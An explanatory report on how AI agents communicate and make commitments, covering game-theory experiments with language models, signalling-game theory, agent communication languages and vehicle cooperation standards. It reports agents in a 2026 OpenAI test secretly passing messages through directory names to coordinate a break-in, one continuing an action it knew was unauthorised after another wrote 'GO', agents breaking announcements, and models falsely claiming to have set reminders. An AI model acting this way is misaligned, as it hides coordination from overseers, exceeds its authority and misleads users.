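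### One Llama agent among four GPT agents

Agents from different companies will often run on different models, so Shi and colleagues also tested different models together. One model exploited another most strongly in the diner's dilemma, a game in which five diners split the bill equally. Each orders either an expensive dish, which gives 10 in enjoyment and costs 8, or a cheap dish, which gives 5 and costs 2.

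1. A diner who switches from the cheap dish to the expensive one gains 5 in enjoyment and adds 6 to the bill. The diner pays only a fifth of that, or 1.2, and so comes out 3.8 ahead whatever the others order.
2. If everybody orders the cheap dish, each diner gets 5 − 2 = 3. If everybody orders the expensive one, each gets 10 − 8 = 2. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma with five players.
3. If four diners order the expensive dish and one the cheap dish, the bill is 34 and each pays 6.8. The four get 3.2 each, and the fifth gets −1.8.

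When a single Llama agent played with four GPT agents and announced first, it earned 0.82 per round and they earned 2.37 each. These averages would result if the GPT agents always ordered the expensive dish and the Llama agent ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds. The Llama agent would then earn 2 − 3.8 × 0.31 = 0.82, and each GPT agent 2 + 1.2 × 0.31 = 2.37. Among four Claude agents, the Llama agent earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62 each. In both groups, the gap was present in all ten rounds.

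The researchers attribute this to differences in how models from different developers interpret announcements. The Llama agent behaved as if the others' announcements were binding, and it tended to order the cheap dish when they said they would. The GPT and Claude agents treated announcements as non-binding and ordered the expensive dish regardless. The Llama agent therefore helped pay for dishes that the others had said they would not order.

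The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap. It rests partly on how often an agent's order matched what another agent had announced. The Llama agent's orders matched the GPT agents' announcements 52% of the time, while the GPT agents' orders matched the Llama agent's announcements 43% of the time. But an agent that always orders the expensive dish will match every announcement of that dish, whether or not the announcement influenced it. Among Claude agents, the result is the reverse of what the explanation predicts. The Llama agent's orders matched 55% of the time and the Claude agents' orders matched 80% of the time, although the Llama agent lost more money there.

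Two other results do not fit easily. The Llama agent broke 47% of its own announcements to the GPT agents, so it evidently did not treat them as binding. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents came out well ahead, 4.38 to 1.53. The researchers do not explain this reversal. With two Llama agents among three Claude agents, the Llama agents lost again.

Suppose the explanation is nevertheless right, and a shared language solves the problem by marking every such announcement as non-binding. The Llama agent, which had misread the others, would then have no reason to order the cheap dish. It would earn 2.00 instead of 0.82, and the GPT agents would earn 2.00 instead of 2.37. But nobody would get the 3.00 that all five could have had by ordering the cheap dish, because each would still gain 3.8 by defecting. Shi and colleagues leave to later work whether clear instructions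 about the meaning of an announcement would change how Llama agents behave.

### Honesty without cooperation

When Claude and GPT agents dined together, neither model exploited the other. All of them ordered the expensive dish in practically every round and earned 2.00. Shi and colleagues report that about nine in ten agents of both models announced the cheap dish in the first round. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive one, and their trust in each other had risen from about 1.3 to about 4.0.

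The payoffs explain why agents could become honest without changing their orders. A false announcement helps its sender only if it persuades another agent to order the cheap dish. After the first round, every agent had seen the others announce one dish and order another, so the lie no longer worked. Ordering the expensive dish still gave an agent a payoff 3.8 higher than ordering the cheap one, so agents had no reason to change their orders and nothing to lose by announcing them truthfully.

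The trust scores rose because the top score was for a player who "reliably follows through", which describes an agent that announces it will order the expensive dish and then orders it. Agents that defected in this way gave each other about 4 out of 5, while the cooperating Llama agents gave each other about 1.

Truth-telling was possible in this situation but not inevitable, because lying carried no penalty either. Five GPT agents playing together were still breaking 92% of their announcements in the tenth round. Five Claude agents broke all of theirs in the first round but only 6% in the second. Honesty in the mixed groups also seems to have depended on the Claude agents. When four Claude agents played with one GPT agent, they broke 10% of their announcements over the ten rounds. When four GPT agents played with one Claude agent, the GPT agents broke 66%, so they can't have been truthful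 from the fourth round on.

Honesty and cooperation sometimes rose together. In the public goods game, Claude agents broke all of their announcements in the first round and 8% in the last, while their payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07. If every agent contributes one more token, each agent's payoff rises by 0.5, so by the last round the Claude agents contributed a little over two of their five tokens on average. GPT agents became just as honest, but their last-round payoff of 5.03 means they contributed almost nothing.

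A record of truthful announcements therefore shows that a partner's words are accurate, but not that the partner will cooperate when it could gain by defecting. Accurate announcements are useful even if the partner doesn't cooperate. If the tractor maker's agent truthfully says it will not ship before payment, the pump maker can look for another supplier instead of waiting.

### Whether the meaning of a message matters

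Messages helped cooperation more in an experiment with much smaller models. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2. Pairs of agents running the same model played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or one of two other games. In half of the 19,200 pairs, both agents wrote a one-sentence message before each move, and neither saw the other's message until both had written theirs.

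The main measure was how often an agent changed its move from one round to the next. Messages cut this from 63.8% to 18.9%. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages also raised mutual cooperation from 42% to 72% of rounds. People usually respond much less to bare announcements in this game.

But without messages, 91.5% of the Qwen agents and 83.2% of the Granite agents changed their move at every opportunity, even in a game called Harmony, where one move is better whatever the partner does. Much of the improvement with messages came from breaking this alternation. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages raised cooperation from 44% to 91% among Qwen agents and from 48% to 76% among Granite agents. Gemma and Falcon agents already cooperated about 70% of the time without messages and about 80% with them. In the stag hunt, messages hardly changed how often these Gemma and Falcon agents chose to hunt.

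Any extra text, regardless of its meaning, might have disturbed the alternation. Lorè and colleagues tested this by taking games the agents had already played and changing only the text shown just before a move. In some versions, they replaced the partner's message with irrelevant sentences, such as "The sky is blue." They calculated from the model's probabilities how likely it was to switch moves between rounds. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of text reduced switching compared with no text. A negative number means switching increased.

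| Text before the move | Qwen | Falcon | Granite | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 7.4 | 4.8 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Irrelevant text, labelled as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −10.9 | −6.4 |

Only the Qwen agents responded clearly better to a real message than to plain irrelevant text, and even for them the irrelevant text had more than half the effect. Falcon agents responded about equally to both. Content did matter when the text was presented as coming from the partner, since nonsense then made all four models less steady than a real message did (last row).

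Another result makes it doubtful that the Qwen agents were learning about their partners' plans. When the researchers presented an agent's own sentence as its partner's message, the effect was just as large, at 13.1 points, so a sensible sentence about the game apparently helped no matter who wrote it.

Other evidence suggests that the models did take in what a message meant, and that they weighed it against the partner's recent behaviour, as a sensible listener would. The researchers gave agents one of two standard sentences, announcing either that the partner would pursue "the mutually beneficial outcome" or that it would put its own score first. In all four models, the effect of the sentence depended on the partner's move in the previous round. With Gemma and Granite, the selfish sentence made switching more likely after one move by the partner and less likely after the other.

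These tests cover only the latest message. Over whole games, messages reduced switching by 83 points among Qwen agents and 74 among Granite agents, far more than the latest message could explain. Earlier messages probably contributed. Writing a message may also have helped, because an agent that has just written that it will cooperate has that sentence in its context when it chooses. That would be welcome, since messages would then steady the speaker as well as inform the listener. But Lorè and colleagues did not measure whether agents did what their own messages announced. The experiment therefore shows that messages made agents switch less and cooperate more, but not whether they kept their promises.

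### Messages compared with binding contracts

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether binding contracts work better than talk alone. They used GPT-5.1 to write 1,535 short scenarios about AI risks, each structured as a simple two-player game. In one, two rival defence ministers each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. A model played both sides, and the researchers recorded how often it reached the best joint outcome.

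Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, then played the scenarios again with an extra passage in the prompt. It described one of five arrangements:

- an exchange of non-binding messages
- a binding contract
- a contract with penalties
- payments that depended on the players' moves
- a trusted mediator who privately recommends a move to each side

Without any of the five mechanisms, the models reached the best joint outcome 62% of the time. The mediator raised this by 31 percentage points. The binding contract raised it by only 3 points, the smallest gain of the five, so non-binding messages did at least as well as the contract.

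Theory predicts the opposite, because a contract that fixes both players' moves in a prisoner's dilemma can make mutual cooperation certain. But in this experiment the contract existed only in the prompt. The models read that the players were bound and could then choose either move. The experiment therefore tested how models react to a description of a commitment, not how they act when they are unable to break one.

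In the game of Chicken, crashes were more common with messages or contracts than without them. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver does best by going straight while the other swerves, and worst in a crash. Both players went straight in 6% of cases without messages or contracts, 26% with non-binding messages, and 38% with contracts. Models often went straight after reading that the other player would swerve, and because the same model played both sides, both drivers could reason this way.

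A real contract would have prevented these crashes by making it impossible for either side to go straight. Merely stating that such a contract existed was more dangerous than ordinary talk, perhaps because it made each side more confident that the other would give way. If a shared language had a phrase for "I am bound to do this", agents would need a way to check that it was true before acting on it. An agent that says it is bound may well act otherwise if its software still lets it choose.

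### How far the figures carry over

How researchers present a game can affect the result as much as the game itself. Cobben and colleagues tested 15 models in prisoner's dilemma scenarios, and both sides cooperated 47% of the time, ranging from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers removed the story and showed only the payoffs, models defected, which is the equilibrium choice, 91% of the time.

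Both experiments by Shi and colleagues gave the models bare rules with explicit payoffs. Models might keep more of their promises in a realistic email exchange about a delivery. But a purchasing agent deals mostly with prices and quantities, so its work may resemble the bare games more than it resembles a story about defence ministers.

None of these figures covers a model released in the second half of 2026, and they are little help in predicting how newer models behave. In the first experiment, Qwen3-30B, one of the smaller models, stuck to its announcements most often. Cobben and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and how often it reached the best joint outcome.

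Shi and colleagues recommend testing the actual combination of models before putting them to work together. This is practical within one company. But the pump maker would need access to the tractor maker's agent, with the instructions it will have on the day of the deal. The pump maker would also have to repeat the test whenever the tractor maker changed the model, and it might never learn of the change.

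## How a shared signalling language arises and how imitators exploit it

The models in these experiments wrote to each other in English, so they did not have to work out what "cooperate" means. Two systems with no common language would first have to create one. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a simple game in which players can do this if they want the same thing. If they don't, cheats can copy a signal that cooperators have learned to trust.

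### How two agents can create a language

Suppose the tractor maker's warehouse system knows whether an order of bearings is on the loading dock, and the pump maker's system has to decide whether to send a truck. The warehouse system can communicate only by switching on a red or a blue light. Each company gets a payoff of 1 if the truck comes when the bearings are ready or stays away when they aren't, and 0 otherwise. The bearings are ready half the time.

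Two arrangements work perfectly: red can mean "ready" and blue "not ready", or the other way round. Lewis called each a signalling system. Because both work equally well, only convention settles what a light means.

Lewis assumed that the players choose rationally and have common knowledge of the situation, as *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* explains. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *Signals* (2008), showed that a signalling language can arise under much weaker assumptions. In one of his models, the players merely become more likely to repeat what has worked.

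1. The sender has one urn for "ready" and one for "not ready", each with a red and a blue ball. The receiver has one urn for each light, each with a "send" and a "wait" ball.
2. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and switches on that light. The receiver draws from the urn for that light and does what the ball says.
3. If the act was right, both players put their ball back and add another of the same kind. If it was wrong, they just put the balls back.

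Suppose the bearings are ready, and the players succeed with red and "send". The sender's "ready" urn now holds two red balls and one blue, so it will show red two times in three when the bearings are ready. When they are not ready, the sender is still equally likely to show either light, but the receiver now responds to red with "wait" only one time in three, compared with half the time for blue. Blue is then more likely to succeed and gain a ball, which makes it more likely to come to mean "not ready".

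Skyrms reports a proof that this process ends in one of the two signalling systems with probability one. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues point out in *Some dynamics of signaling games* that such learners need not know they are playing a game with somebody else.

### Languages that stay incomplete

Success is less certain when one state is much more common than the other. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, a later chapter of the book, Skyrms considers large populations in which strategies that earn more spread. Suppose the bearings are ready 90% of the time. A receiver that always sends a truck is right 90% of the time without looking at the lights. If all receivers do this, senders have no reason to make their lights informative, and half of them might always show red while the other half always show blue. A new receiver that responds to the lights would then be right only half the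 time, so it would die out.

A little random mutation removes this trap if the more common state has a probability below about 0.78. Above that, only some populations develop a language. High stakes can also make up for a state's rarity. For example, predators may seldom appear, but an animal that ignores the warning may not survive.

With three states, three signals and three acts, players can also settle on a language that only partly works. In 4.7% of the simulations that Skyrms describes, one signal ended up covering two states while the other two signals both meant the third. The players then succeeded only two thirds of the time, and no newcomer with a better code could do well among them. Skyrms had once called the emergence of meaning "a moral certainty", and he conceded that he was wrong, although mutation seems to fix this problem too.

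### The secret handshake

The bearings example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm gains by cheating. Arthur Robson showed in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) how cooperators could use a new signal to establish themselves among defectors. Wiseman and Yilankaya worked out the resulting cycle in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (1999). With the bearings payoffs used earlier, it runs as follows.

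1. Everybody defects and gets 1.
2. A few newcomers start to send a signal that nobody has used before, the "secret handshake". They cooperate with anyone who sends it and defect against everyone else. They get 2 from each other and 1 from the old defectors, who still get 1 from everybody. If handshakers make up a share *x* of the population, they average 1 + *x*. They are therefore always ahead, and they take over.
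3. Everybody now cooperates and gets 2. Then an imitator appears, which sends the handshake and defects. It gets 3 from a handshaker and 1 from another imitator, while a handshaker gets 2 from its own kind and 0 from an imitator. Whatever the mixture, imitators are 1 ahead, so they take over in turn.
4. Everybody again defects and gets 1. The old handshake no longer tells anyone anything, but cooperators with a fresh one can invade exactly as the first ones did.

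Wiseman and Yilankaya calculated that as mutations become very rare, the population cooperates half the time on average. In the published version, they state more cautiously that it cooperates "a positive fraction of the time". In their simulations, cooperation could last for long periods, and it generally did better when mutual cooperation yielded much more than mutual defection and cheating a cooperator yielded little extra.

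Imitators are much less successful in the stag hunt. Suppose everybody uses the handshake and hunts, except for a few imitators who send it but choose the safe option. With Aumann's payoffs, hunting is the better choice as long as more than seven in eight partners hunt, so imitators do better only if they already exceed one eighth of the population. A few of them would die out. This agrees with Robson's conclusion that a handshake can permanently move a population to the better equilibrium of a coordination game, but can improve outcomes in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma only temporarily.

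A common language for AI systems from different companies would work poorly as a secret handshake. It has to be public so that new companies can adopt it, which means cheats can read the specification too. Cooperators could switch to a private code, but then they could not recognise honest strangers. A public signal can distinguish honest agents from cheats only if something prevents cheats from copying it, such as having to give up more than they would gain by cheating.

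### Whether a larger stock of signals helps

Even so, Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms (2011) found in *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation* that cooperators do better when more signals are available. In their model, members of a finite population send each other signals before they play, and the signals have no prior meaning. Huttegger and colleagues explain that the result holds for small populations in which members imitate those who earn more and rarely try anything new. With a large set of signals, such a population may cooperate most of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, although defection is the game's only equilibrium.

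Part of the reason is probably that an imitator has to find the right signal. If new strategies choose signals at random, a new defector has a one in two chance of sending the current handshake when there are two signals, and one in a hundred when there are a hundred. New cooperators can use any of the other 99.

A small population can also stay honest for long periods because honesty improves payoffs more than lying does. Huttegger and colleagues illustrate this with a game that we can picture as one between a supplier and a buyer. The supplier always wants a large order, but the buyer wants one only when demand is high, which happens 40% of the time.

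| What happens | Supplier's average payoff | Buyer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer ignores the message and orders little | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| The supplier reports demand truthfully and the buyer believes it | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| The supplier always reports high demand and the buyer believes it | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Only the first row is an equilibrium. But the supplier gains 0.40 by moving from the first row to the second, and only another 0.12 by moving to the third. Strategies spread by imitation, and a small improvement is less likely to spread than a large one. In this calculation, the population therefore spends 57% of its time communicating perfectly and only 19% in equilibria. The effect fades as the population grows.

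A large vocabulary of signals probably would not protect AI agents. It slows down only imitators that find their signals by chance, as they do in these models, where new strategies arise blindly. An AI agent that has seen a handshake work once can repeat it, and its operator can work out how much a lie would earn.

*Evolution of costly signaling and partial cooperation* describes a similar cycle in which nobody invents a new signal. When a signal becomes rare, agents lose their adaptation to it, so a strategy that cooperates with its senders gives up little payoff and can spread. About half of the strategies in this model were cooperative, but the most common result was that one player cooperated while the other defected.

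### Codes that learning agents invented

Before language models became dominant, researchers often studied communication by training neural networks that started without any language. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had pairs of such agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had its own values for the items, which the other could not see. The agents took turns making proposals until one accepted the other's latest proposal. If time ran out first, neither got anything.

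The researchers varied how the agents could communicate. On one channel, an agent saw the other's actual proposal, which became binding if accepted. On another, it saw only a string of arbitrary symbols. An agent that saw only symbols had to accept or reject a proposal it could not see. Agents in self-interested pairs were rewarded only for their own items, while agents in "prosocial" pairs were rewarded for the total that both received. The table shows the average total as a share of the highest possible total.

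| Agents | No messages | Symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 77% | 75% | 87% |
| Prosocial | 95% | 99% | 92% |

Symbols did not help the self-interested agents. Their messages consisted mostly of a single symbol, and one agent or the other, at random, took all the items. This is a babbling equilibrium, or close to one, because a self-interested agent could have asked for every item while sending whatever symbols made the other accept, so the other had no reason to learn what the symbols meant.

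The prosocial agents did learn to use the symbols, but sending messages raised their total by only four percentage points, from 95% to 99% of the maximum.

Cao and colleagues conclude that language needs cooperation to emerge, which they consider consistent with Crawford and Sobel's theory. They overstate the theory when they write that we should expect no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. Crawford and Sobel's biased sender can still convey some information if the bias is small, as the manufacturer's agent did with "few" and "many". The agents may also have failed partly because they did not interact repeatedly. Cao and colleagues suspect that agents who remembered earlier rounds could punish a partner whose symbols did not match its proposals.

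The self-interested agents succeeded with visible proposals, but unlike the symbols, these proposals had meanings fixed in advance and were binding once accepted. The experiment therefore can't show whether fixed meanings would have helped without the binding force, which is what a designer of a shared language would most like to know.

Agents may also fail to communicate because they have nothing useful to tell each other. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) describes agents that could send messages before playing simple games. When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the agents never learned to communicate, whatever the payoffs were, apparently because each could adapt to how the other usually played. When the payoffs changed at random each round, the agents learned to send useful information, which benefited both if their interests partly agreed.

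For agents in sharper conflict, the evidence is mostly negative or missing. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) mentions another experiment in which cheap talk failed among self-interested agents, this time in multi-step social dilemmas. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) found only one work on agents that compete without any common goal.

### "Hold" and "go"

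Language models already have words, but they can still improvise conventions for communicating. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks left each other messages in the names of directories on a server they could all reach, although the company had meant to keep them apart. They used the messages to coordinate a break-in at another company. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to figures from the AI evaluator METR reported by Business Standard (2026).

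OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives examples of how the agents used this message board. One agent asked the others to "HOLD" while it prepared its next step. Others complied, and one noted in its reasoning that it could wait "for GO". Another agent asked whether it should email a real person, requesting "CONSENT or VETO". The reply was a refusal, and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes the reaction of the agent that asked: "Clear VETO, do not email."

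The agents didn't need trial and error to learn these words, because the words took their meanings from English. Most of the agents also ran on the same internal model and were stuck on similar tasks. Their situation was close to Lewis's case, in which a signal works without requiring any sacrifice from the sender because both sides gain from coordinating. The agents were less cooperative when pausing would presumably have meant giving something up. One complained that others, whose activity was blocking its work, had "ignored our pause requests".

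The message "GO" caused a different problem. One agent had stopped because it recognised that its next action was unauthorised. Another agent then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued, reasoning that "GO authorization arrived!" The word can mean either that it is somebody's turn or that they have permission. No agent on the board had the authority to give permission, and the first agent did not check who had sent the message.

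These examples show that agents can adopt a convention within days, but not how reliably they follow it. OpenAI published a small selection of the messages and did not report how often agents obeyed a "HOLD". The agents were also copies of one model, so their behaviour is little evidence of how agents from different developers would act, since those agents may treat the same announcement differently.

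### What inherited English leaves unsettled

According to *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), agents in the older experiments began with random parameters and no vocabulary. A language model has already learned a vocabulary from human text, so it does not need thousands of rounds to find out what "ready" means. Sharing English therefore solves most of Lewis's problem before two agents interact.

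Agents that know the same word can still understand it differently. At a dinner for technology founders in New York, 14 of the guests' AI agents held their own party in a chatroom. The opening message invited each agent to state an "ask" (a request for help) and a "give" (an offer of help). According to a New York Times report in The Indian Express, some agents misunderstood and asked a question instead of requesting a favour.

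That mistake was visible at once, but a mismatch in a contract can stay hidden much longer. Lewis's players fail half the time at first and learn from these failures. Two agents that write in English nearly always succeed from the start, so they get few chances to discover where their meanings differ. Suppose the two manufacturers' agents differ on whether "ship on Tuesday" refers to departure or arrival. If the truck normally makes the trip in an afternoon, both readings fit 99 orders out of 100. The agents discover the disagreement only when a truck leaves late on Tuesday and arrives on Wednesday, and by then the pump maker's production line may have stopped.

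## What a statement of commitment should mean

A specification could easily settle whether "ship on Tuesday" refers to departure or arrival. It is harder to decide whether "we will ship on Tuesday" should describe what the tractor maker's agent has in mind or create an obligation that exists regardless. In the 1990s, designers of languages for software agents mostly defined messages by what the sender had in mind, and critics objected that nobody could check this from outside.

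### Messages defined by what the sender believes

Philosophers of language had long pointed out that people do things by speaking, such as promising, ordering or naming a ship. Two languages for software agents built on this idea. KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) came out of a US defence research programme in the late 1980s. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body, followed with FIPA-ACL in the 1990s. Both languages label each message with the act it performs, such as telling or requesting. According to *The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026), FIPA-ACL standardised 22 such acts, each with formal conditions for its use and an intended effect.

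The conditions concern the sender's mind. In Arcol, the France Télécom language on which FIPA based its standard, the tractor maker's agent may inform the pump maker's agent that the bearings are in the warehouse only if three things hold:

- It believes that they are there.
- It believes that the pump maker's agent does not already think so.
- It intends the pump maker's agent to come to believe it.

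Neither KQML nor Arcol included promising as a basic act. An agent that wanted to promise delivery could only report that it intended to deliver, which did not commit it to delivering.

Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, asked whether an independent observer could tell if an agent was using a language as its definition requires. With definitions like these, the observer generally cannot. Suppose the bearings are not in the warehouse. The agent broke the rules if it knew this, but not if its stock records were wrong, and the pump maker can't tell which. Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, argues that such definitions do not suit agents built by different parties, because there is no uniform way to determine what those agents believe and intend. One program may keep a list of sentences labeled "beliefs" while another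 has no such list, and two programs with identical lists may still act differently.

The conditions also made business difficult. An agent that must be sincere, and can assume that everyone else is, cannot haggle. It can't even close a deal by writing "So the price is $9,000", because it knows the other side already believes this. Liu blames the failure of these early languages on the impossibility of testing compliance, the elaborate shared vocabularies they needed, and their poor fit with the web.

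Language models weaken the objection slightly, because they write out reasoning that somebody can read. But a company normally keeps its agent's reasoning private, and the explanations that Shi and colleagues collected often didn't mention the announcement that the agent had broken. Even a sincere agent can also change its plan later.

### Obligations that both sides can see

Singh's alternative is to define a message by the obligation it creates. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh calls this obligation a social commitment. It has four main parts, shown here for the bearings:

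| Part | Meaning | In the sale of the bearings |
|---|---|---|
| Debtor | Who owes something | The tractor maker |
| Creditor | To whom it is owed | The pump maker |
| Antecedent | The condition | The payment clears by noon on Monday |
| Consequent | What the debtor has to bring about | The bearings leave the warehouse by midnight on Tuesday |

The obligation does not depend on what either agent believes or intends, just as a winning bidder at an auction owes the price even if they never meant to pay.

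A social commitment is weaker than a commitment in Schelling's sense. It records what the tractor maker owes, but the tractor maker can still refuse to ship.

If all goes well, the obligation passes through three stages.

1. **Creation.** On Friday the tractor maker's agent sends an offer. The two companies' shared specification defines an offer as creating this obligation, so it now exists, but only conditionally.
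2. **Activation.** The payment clears at ten o'clock on Monday. The condition is now true, and the tractor maker owes the shipment outright. Singh's term for this is that the commitment becomes "detached".
3. **Discharge.** A truck leaves with the bearings on Tuesday afternoon, and the tractor maker owes nothing more.

If the bearings are still in the warehouse after midnight on Tuesday, the tractor maker has violated the commitment. If the payment never arrives, the condition never comes true and the tractor maker has done nothing wrong. The tractor maker may also ship before the pump maker pays, because Singh does not require the condition to come true first.

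Either company can also end the obligation early. The tractor maker, as debtor, can cancel it, and the pump maker, as creditor, can release the tractor maker from it. A release never counts against the debtor, but a cancellation may. Under Singh's test, an agent complies with a protocol if it discharges every commitment of its own that becomes active. The tractor maker can therefore withdraw its offer on Saturday without breaking any rule, but withdrawing it on Monday afternoon, after the payment, is a breach.

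This distinction could help when operators want to be able to cancel their agents' mistakes. A specification could state exactly how long each side has to cancel, and the other side could then wait until that period ends before relying on the deal.

The pump maker can apply Singh's test without seeing the tractor maker's code. It needs only the messages and evidence of two events, the payment and the truck's departure. A bank can confirm the payment, and a signed payment mandate can show what the buyer authorised, but the departure is harder to prove. The tractor maker could load a crate of scrap metal on the truck. As with Schelling's salesman, the parties have to settle for a condition they can check.

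### Getting the conditions right

Writing down obligations precisely can expose gaps that are easy to miss in ordinary English. Suppose the tractor maker must ship if the pump maker pays, and the pump maker must pay if the tractor maker ships. Neither company has to act until the other does, so both can do nothing forever without breaking a promise.

The companies can avoid this because, in Singh's scheme, one commitment can refer to another. When the pump maker accepts the offer, it could commit to paying by noon on Monday on the sole condition that the tractor maker's commitment exists. That condition is already met, so the pump maker has to pay, and the tractor maker then has to ship. This settles who goes first, but it doesn't reduce the pump maker's risk of paying and then not receiving the shipment.

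Claims of fact can create obligations too. Singh distinguishes "practical" commitments, to do something, from "dialectical" ones, to stand behind a claim. If the tractor maker's agent says there are 4,000 bearings in stock when there are only 2,500, the agent has violated a dialectical commitment, whether it lied or misread its records. Someone can establish the violation by counting the bearings, without knowing what the agent believed.

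The same word can create different obligations in different trades. A merchant who quotes a price for goods is usually committed to selling at that price, but traders treat a broker's quote for a stock as information only. To understand each other, agents from different companies must therefore agree on the conventions of a particular trade as well as a vocabulary. Singh has come to doubt that a general-purpose language for agents is a good idea. On this view, the two manufacturers would do better with a small protocol for buying parts than with a universal language of promises.

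A marketplace can provide both the conventions and a penalty. In one of Singh's examples, a seller on eBay owes a buyer some goods, and eBay is the context of the commitment because it might punish a seller who does not ship. The meaning of the seller's message does not depend on how well eBay enforces the commitment.

### Promising only one's own behaviour

In Singh's scheme, a debtor may delegate an obligation to somebody else. Promise theory starts from a stricter rule, which *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) states as "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." Mark Burgess proposed the theory in 2004 in connection with CFEngine, a program whose agents manage computers in data centres.

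Suppose the tractor maker has no trucks. It can promise to hand the bearings to a haulier on Tuesday, but it can't promise that they will arrive on Wednesday, because that depends on the haulier. It can also make a conditional promise to deliver on Wednesday if the haulier turns up. Burgess counts this conditional promise as complete only once the haulier has promised to come and the tractor maker has told the pump maker that it accepts the haulier's promise. The pump maker then knows whose behaviour it is relying on.

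The receiver has to make a promise as well. In Burgess's notation, an offer has a plus sign and an acceptance has a minus sign, and only their overlap can take effect. If the tractor maker offers 4,000 bearings and the pump maker agrees to take 3,000, the deal covers 3,000. Imposing something on an agent that has not agreed to accept it usually fails, because the agent has no obligation to take notice.

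Burgess and Singh differ most over who is at fault when a promise fails. Singh holds that the debtor is in violation. Burgess holds the receiver responsible for relying on the promise, since no promise is certain and the receiver could have arranged a second supplier. Arranging one is sensible for a buyer that has not yet paid. But if the pump maker has already paid, a second supplier will keep its production line running but won't recover the money, and a rule that blames only the buyer gives the seller no reason to ship.

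A specification could still combine the two approaches by using Singh's obligations but letting an agent take on only those that concern its own behaviour. The pump maker would then have separate commitments from the tractor maker and the haulier. If a delivery was late, the pump maker could tell which of them had failed.

Burgess also describes a trade-off between small and large shared vocabularies. A small vocabulary can give each word a precise meaning, but it limits what agents can say, and the receiver may still misunderstand unless both sides use the same version. A large vocabulary lets an agent explain what it means, but the other agent may still understand it differently. Agents could get some of both advantages by negotiating in English and recording the result in a small formal language.

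### How automated vehicles announce their plans

Engineers have already had to distinguish several kinds of announcement for automated vehicles. SAE International's standard J3216, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2020), sorts the ways vehicles and roadside equipment cooperate into four classes.

| Class | What the message does | Example |
|---|---|---|
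| Status sharing | Reports how things are | A vehicle's position, or the current colour of a traffic light |
| Intent sharing | Reports what the sender plans to do | A vehicle's planned path, or when the light will change |
| Agreement seeking | Proposes a joint plan | Two vehicles arranging a merge |
| Prescriptive | Tells the receiver what to do | A roadside system directing a merge |

J3216 defines terms and does not specify messages, but its classes separate things that an English sentence can blur. A vehicle that shares its planned path has told nearby vehicles what it intends to do, and it may have to change that plan if a child runs into the road. Two vehicles that have agreed on a merge can expect more of each other.

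Explicit labels would have helped with the message "GO", which one of OpenAI's agents mistook for permission. J3216 puts instructions in a separate class, and an automated vehicle obeys one only in circumstances where its makers designed it to. This fits Burgess's rule that the receiver must accept an instruction before it can take effect.

Real systems combine the classes. SAE International's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a merge in which roadside equipment directs the vehicles, and the vehicles share their status or seek agreement. It also includes a procedure for testing the arrangement in simulation and on a test track.

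Vehicles have two advantages over trading companies. A collision is bad for both vehicles, so one that intends to brake usually benefits if the vehicle behind relies on its message. The receiver can also often check a message against its own sensors. Taxonomy for Connected Cooperative and Automated Mobility gives an example of *status-sharing cooperation* in which a device at a crosswalk warns that a pedestrian is approaching, and an automated vehicle may combine the warning with what it detects itself. The pump maker can't check the tractor maker's messages this way because it has no sensor in the tractor maker's warehouse.

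### Promises that an agent cannot keep

An agent can fully understand what a promise means and still make one that it has no means of keeping. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, use the example of a chatbot that says "I will remind you tomorrow" but runs only when the user writes to it. They call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or operating setup could carry it out. There are three possible reasons:

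- The agent has no tool for the task, such as when it promises an email but cannot send one.
- It will not be running when the time comes.
- Somebody else would have to act, and the agent has no way to pass on the request.

An agent may also promise a reminder without calling its reminder tool, so the reminder never comes even though the agent could have set it. Or it may claim to have set a reminder when it has not. Tang and colleagues counted both problems as failures, along with empty promises.

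Four open-weight models, each with 8 to 14 billion parameters that anybody can download, received 293 requests for later action, such as reminding a user to pay the rent, reporting when a software test finishes, or remembering an allergy. The table shows how often the models failed as general assistants when nobody had told them whether they could act later.

| Tools | Failing responses |
|---|---|
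| None | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory | 28.8% |
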